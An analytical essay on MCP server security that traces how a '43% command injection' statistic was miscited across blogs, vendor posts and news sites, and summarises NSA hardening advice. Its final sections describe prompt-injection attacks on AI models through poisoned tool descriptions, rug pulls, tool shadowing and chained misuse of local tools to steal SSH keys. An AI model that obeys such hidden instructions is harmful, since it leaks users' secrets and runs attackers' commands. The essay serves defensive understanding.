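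The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), removed protocol-level sessions and their header. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues its own identifier, which comes back as an ordinary tool argument and needs checking like any other. The revision also lets developers use all of JSON Schema, the language for describing arguments, to write more precise rules about what a tool accepts, but it doesn't require them to. The list of changes includes nothing about message signing or sandboxing.

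These changes help only when servers adopt them. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. There is no sign that Equixly's post prompted the revisions. The first authorization framework came before the post, and the change lists for March 2025 and July 2026 do not mention the company.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave more detailed advice in May 2026 in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which recommends checking every tool call against a defined schema, the expected range of values and the setting in which the program will use them. An argument can look harmless on its own and still have a dangerous effect. In the agency's example, an attacker manipulates the `context` argument of a mathematics tool to make the tool read or write files, while the mathematical input looks normal. The agency also advises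 against passing arguments of uncertain origin between components.

Validation can fail, so the NSA also recommends treating every tool call as potentially high-risk and running each tool in a sandbox. It names built-in operating system features for this, including AppContainers on Windows and AppArmor and seccomp on Linux. A server should have no access to files or internal networks that it doesn't need, and filtering outgoing connections can make it harder to send stolen data elsewhere. An injected command could still run under these limits, but it might not be able to read keys or send them out.

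In the Hacker News thread, AlexCoventry had suggested running MCP tools on a separate machine that held no secrets, and vlovich123 had replied that this would not stop a malicious tool from manipulating the model into misusing other tools. Isolation works well against command injection because the damage happens on the machine where the server runs. It helps less when an assistant needs access to private email or a company database, because the isolated machine then has to contain sensitive data.

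The NSA also recommends signing messages and giving them expiry times, which supports part of Dalla Piazza's criticism, though it does not cite Equixly. It writes that researchers have made the risks "concrete", but its source is a collection of deliberately vulnerable servers built for demonstrations. The servers prove that the attacks work, but not how often anyone has used them against real users.

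### The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic

The same disagreement came up again in 2026, when the security company OX Security reported a problem with how MCP applications start local servers. An application starts a local server by running a command, so anyone who can choose that command can choose which program runs. OX Security considered this a vulnerability, while Anthropic called the behaviour expected. The flaws Equixly described occur later, in how a server handles tool arguments once it is running.

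Anthropic's position is easy to defend when users choose the command themselves, because they can already run any program on their own computers. It is weaker when an application takes the command from someone else. For example, a website that lets visitors set up MCP servers on its owner's machines could let them run programs there, which they couldn't do before. The remaining disagreement is about who should prevent this. MCP's developers could restrict which commands an application may run, but legitimate servers need many different ones. If they don't, every application's developer has to keep strangers from choosing the command, and some will fail.

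## How the figure was cited and how it changed

In the Equixly post, Dalla Piazza claimed only that 43% of "tested implementations" contained command-injection flaws. Later writers who cited the figure changed what it covered, the type of flaw and who they credited with finding it. In 2026 a second 43% figure appeared, based on different data, and some pages presented what is probably Equixly's figure as a new result.

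### Cross's article of April 2025

Elena Cross's *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, from April 2025, cites Equixly first in a list of attacks on MCP. "Over 43% of MCP server implementations tested by Equixly had unsafe shell calls," Cross wrote. The sentence keeps Equixly's name and the word "tested", but nothing in Equixly's post supports "over".

The change from "command injection flaws" to "unsafe shell calls" matters more. A server can call a shell harmlessly, so Cross's version would be much less surprising.

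Cross also printed a quotation, credited to "Equixly security research", about remote code execution emerging "again — in 2025". The quotation is not in Equixly's post. It paraphrases Dalla Piazza, who wrote that he was surprised to be "still seeing" such flaws emerge in 2025. Cross also wrote the well-known one-line version of the notification flaw and labelled it "simplified". It was easier to copy than Equixly's code, which was published as images.

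*The "S" in MCP Stands for Security* ends by promoting ScanMCP.com, a proposed scanner for MCP tools. In the Hacker News thread about the article, the commenter yismail suspected that all of it was machine-written. The account was new that day, the profile picture looked generated, and yismail could find no other trace of the named author, Elena Cross. Another commenter, ricardobeat, guessed that the article was paid marketing for the scanner. Nobody in the thread proved either suspicion. A third commenter, aledalgrande, quoted the 43% sentence as fact and asked how programmers could "fall into this" every time. The thread probably brought the figure to many people who never opened Equixly's post.

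### Docker's two uses

In the introduction to *MCP Horror Stories*, a blog post of 31 July 2025, Docker promised "a comprehensive analysis of thousands of MCP servers". The post then gives the 43% figure twice without naming Equixly. Docker makes software for running programs in containers, which are isolated from the rest of the computer, and the post recommends Docker's own MCP products as the remedy. Several later pages that repeat the number also sell scanners, audits or training.

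Docker first used the figure in a section on OAuth logins, where it called OAuth flaws the most severe class, "with command injection flaws affecting 43% of analyzed servers". Its example is CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects AI applications to remote MCP servers. Kumar (2026), in *MCP Security Statistics 2026*, dates the CVE's publication to 9 July 2025, more than three months after Equixly's post.

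Equixly's figure doesn't apply to the mcp-remote flaw, because the attacker is different in each case. With mcp-remote, a malicious server sends a hostile address during login, and the user's computer runs part of it as a command. In Equixly's findings, the server has the flaw, and the attacker is whoever supplies the tool argument. A count of flawed servers can't measure how many users are exposed to malicious ones.

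Docker's second use of the figure is correctly placed under command injection, but the evidence cited with it is inconsistent with 43%. Docker first cited an analysis of thousands of servers by the security company Backslash Security, which had found "dozens of instances" of servers that allow arbitrary command execution. Docker then wrote that "independent assessments confirm" the 43%. Dozens among thousands is at most about 5%, which would be 99 servers out of 2,000. Backslash Security's count also included servers that allowed command execution through bugs other than command injection, such as path traversal. Its result is therefore much closer to the low counts of later studies than to 43%.

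Docker also reported that 33% of servers allowed "unrestricted URL fetches" and 22% allowed access to files "outside intended directories", crediting both figures to an unnamed academic study on the preprint site arXiv. This is probably the study by Hasan and colleagues, because Docker also gives their figure of 5.5% for poisoned tool descriptions. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes their study as the first large-scale study of MCP servers. But Hasan and colleagues found general vulnerabilities of any type in only 7.2% of their 1,899 servers, so they could not have found a file-access flaw in 22%.

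The 22% matches Equixly's figure for path traversal, and "outside intended directories" is also Equixly's phrase. The source of the 33% is less clear. Equixly had written that 30% of servers "permitted unrestricted URL fetching", so the wording matches but the number doesn't. Docker may have miscopied the number or taken it from a third page that had already changed it. Three of Equixly's four figures seem to have ended up in Docker's post, with two of them credited to academics.

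Docker's guide *MCP Security* (16 September 2025) uses the 43% figure again but no longer ties it to OAuth. It credits the figure to "security researchers analyzing the MCP ecosystem", which suggests a much wider survey than one company's test of some popular servers.

### What the news sites made of it

Two technology news sites summarised the July post, and each introduced a different error. InfoQ's *A Security Nightmare* wrongly presents the numbers as the result of "Docker's analysis of thousands of MCP servers". It also describes "over 43% of MCP tools" as affected by command injection. Equixly never reported a share of tools, which differs from a share of servers because one server usually offers several tools.

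heise online's *MCP security nightmare* is more careful about where the numbers came from. It points out that Docker was relying on studies by security companies. But it follows Docker in putting the 43% under OAuth, and makes the connection more explicit: malicious OAuth processes can inject code into clients, and 43 percent of the servers analysed "are affected by this". By this point a figure about careless handling of tool arguments had become one about malicious logins.

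The download count for mcp-remote changed in a similar way as it was cited. Docker wrote that the flaw "compromises nearly half a million developer environments", and InfoQ repeated the claim. The figure was based on 437,000 downloads, but one developer can download a package many times, and downloading a vulnerable package doesn't mean that an attacker has exploited it.

### The second 43%

In early 2026, writers began to use 43% to mean a share of published CVEs. *MCP Security 2026* (2026), a blog article from March, covers "30+" MCP flaws that it dates to January and February. It classes 43% as exec or shell injection, 20% as flaws in surrounding tools such as clients and inspectors, 13% as authentication bypass, 10% as path traversal and 14% as other problems. Kumar gives the count behind the first figure, 13 of 30. The next three percentages fit 6, 4 and 3 flaws out of 30. The remaining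 4 would be 13%, not 14%, so someone probably got 14% by subtracting the other percentages from 100.

This 43% is clearly a share of findings, and Equixly's number probably is too. The two may therefore be the same kind of measurement, but they are based on different flaws, since Equixly's March 2025 post can't have included CVEs from 2026.

*MCP Security 2026* gives no source for its breakdown, which probably comes from kai_security_ai, an account on the blogging site DEV Community whose posts carry the byline "autonomous AI security researcher". The account's post of 24 February 2026, *The Fourth Layer* (kai_security_ai, 2026), refers to an analysis, published three weeks earlier, of 30 CVEs and gives an updated list. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026), a digest of 5 March, lists an article called "MCP's first year: what 30 CVEs and 500 server scans tell us". That article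 is probably the original analysis, since kai_security_ai describes a dataset of 523 scanned servers in *Someone Asked My MCP Security API How to Exploit a Vulnerable Server*.

The updated list contains 13 server flaws from functions that run code or commands, 10 from `exec` in Node.js and 3 from `eval` in Python. The total for servers was 25 in both versions of the list, so these 13 were probably among the original 30 and gave the 43%. But `eval` runs text as Python code without involving a shell, so by a strict definition only 10 of the 30, or 33%, were command injection. That is close to He and colleagues' 29%. kai_security_ai gives the updated list's total as 33, but the categories add up to 32.

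It is also unclear which flaws the 30 were. He et al. accepted only 24 CVEs for the whole history of MCP up to February 2026, though their rules may have been stricter. They warn that simple keyword searches are unreliable because the letters MCP have other meanings. In *Your MCP Server Is Probably Vulnerable*, Blaine names CVE-2025-6514 as the "worst offender" among the flaws that researchers filed in January and February 2026, but that flaw became public in July 2025. Either the set goes back further than two months, or Blaine included an older case.

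The breakdown changed as others repeated it. AI Agent Digest's *30 CVEs in 60 Days* gives 13% for path traversal instead of 10%. On 30 April, AgentLair (2026) applied the original five percentages to "all 2026 filings". All five are unlikely to have stayed the same after two more months of CVEs, so these appear to be the old figures, relabelled.

AgentLair also said that shell injection dominates because MCP applications start local servers as separate processes "by design", which is the behaviour OX Security and Anthropic argued about. This explanation is doubtful because it can't account for the `exec` flaws in the February list, where the servers themselves passed unchecked text to a shell.

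### The "February 2026 audit"

A third version looks like a new confirmation of Equixly's result. Smith's *MCP Security Crisis*, a summary of an April 2026 article, reports that "43% of public servers" were vulnerable to command execution. It gives the source only as "February 2026 Audit", without naming the auditor or describing the sample, although most of the neighbouring statistics name a company. The site labels the summary both "AI-Generated" and "Corroborated".

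Septim Labs' *MCP Server Vulnerability Checklist (2026 Edition)* (2026) opens with the same claim and lists Smith's page among its sources. It describes that page as a collection of findings by four security companies, but Smith does not attribute the 43% figure to any of them.

There may have been no February 2026 audit. Equixly (2026) repeated its own figures in an article of 26 February 2026, citing "Dalla Piazza, 2025", and a writer may have mistaken the article's date for the date of the tests. Kumar may have made a milder form of the same mistake. He names Equixly and keeps the words "tested MCP servers", which few others did, but dates the assessment "2025–Feb 2026". The claim could also have come from the count of CVEs, which dates from February too, but Equixly's article seems more likely because it was about servers.

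When Equixly restated the figure nearly a year later, it still described the 43% as a share of popular servers. This suggests that the original figure was not a share of findings, but the evidence is weak because whoever wrote the new article may have copied the old list.

Another company's figure can make the 43% look better supported than it is. Endor Labs' *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* reports that 34% of 2,614 MCP implementations "use sensitive APIs related to Command Injection", meaning that they call functions that can be dangerous. *MCP Security 2026* describes this as over a third being "susceptible to command injection" and calls Endor Labs' research an "academic security survey". It thus presents risky calls as flaws, whereas Cross had described flaws as shell calls. A reader who sees 34% and 43% on neighbouring pages may think that two tests roughly agree, but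 Endor Labs hadn't counted confirmed flaws.

### Old flaws and poisoned descriptions

Dalla Piazza used his figures to argue that MCP was repeating the history of the web. He called the return of command injection "a regression in security" and compared MCP to early web applications. Endor Labs later made much the same argument, as did Tenable's *AI Security*, which blames the speed of development for the neglect of "security basics" and gives authentication as its first example.

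The shell injection in git-mcp-server is enough to show, without the 43% figure, that an old mistake can recur in a new kind of program. A percentage is needed only to say how common the mistake is, and the misquotations mislead readers about that. A company that reads "43% of public servers" has reason to expect the flaw in nearly half of the servers it installs, but none of the later counts supports that expectation.

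At about the same time, the security company Invariant Labs wrote about poisoned tool descriptions, a problem with less precedent on the web. These descriptions contain instructions that the user often doesn't see. *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security* gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers. The description also contains instructions for the model to read the user's SSH key, and the tool has a spare text argument in which the model could send the key back. A server can also change its descriptions after the user has approved the server, which is called a "rug pull".

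Cross listed these attacks right after Equixly's finding, as if they were all one problem. The commenter lbeurerkellner, who had written Invariant's post, separated them in the Hacker News thread, arguing that the main difficulty was the context that servers share rather than the isolation of individual servers. The host puts every server's descriptions into that context, so an untrusted server can change how the model uses a trusted one. Invariant called this tool shadowing. It requires no bug in either server's code, and removing the shell does not prevent it.

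TeMPOraL argued in the thread that the web never solved the problem of letting users freely combine services that don't trust one another. Browsers are built to prevent this kind of mixing, and companies negotiate specific integrations with each other instead. If that's right, developers can copy the web's defenses against command injection, but the web offers no equally good defense against poisoned descriptions.

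The two problems can also combine. A user might connect an assistant to a malicious remote server and a legitimate local one that has a command-injection flaw. The remote server's tool description could include instructions for the model to call the local notification tool with a malicious message. The remote server's operator could then run commands on the user's computer, which the operator could not reach directly. Fixing the local server's flaw would block this attack, but the poisoned description could still lead the model to misuse any other tool it has.
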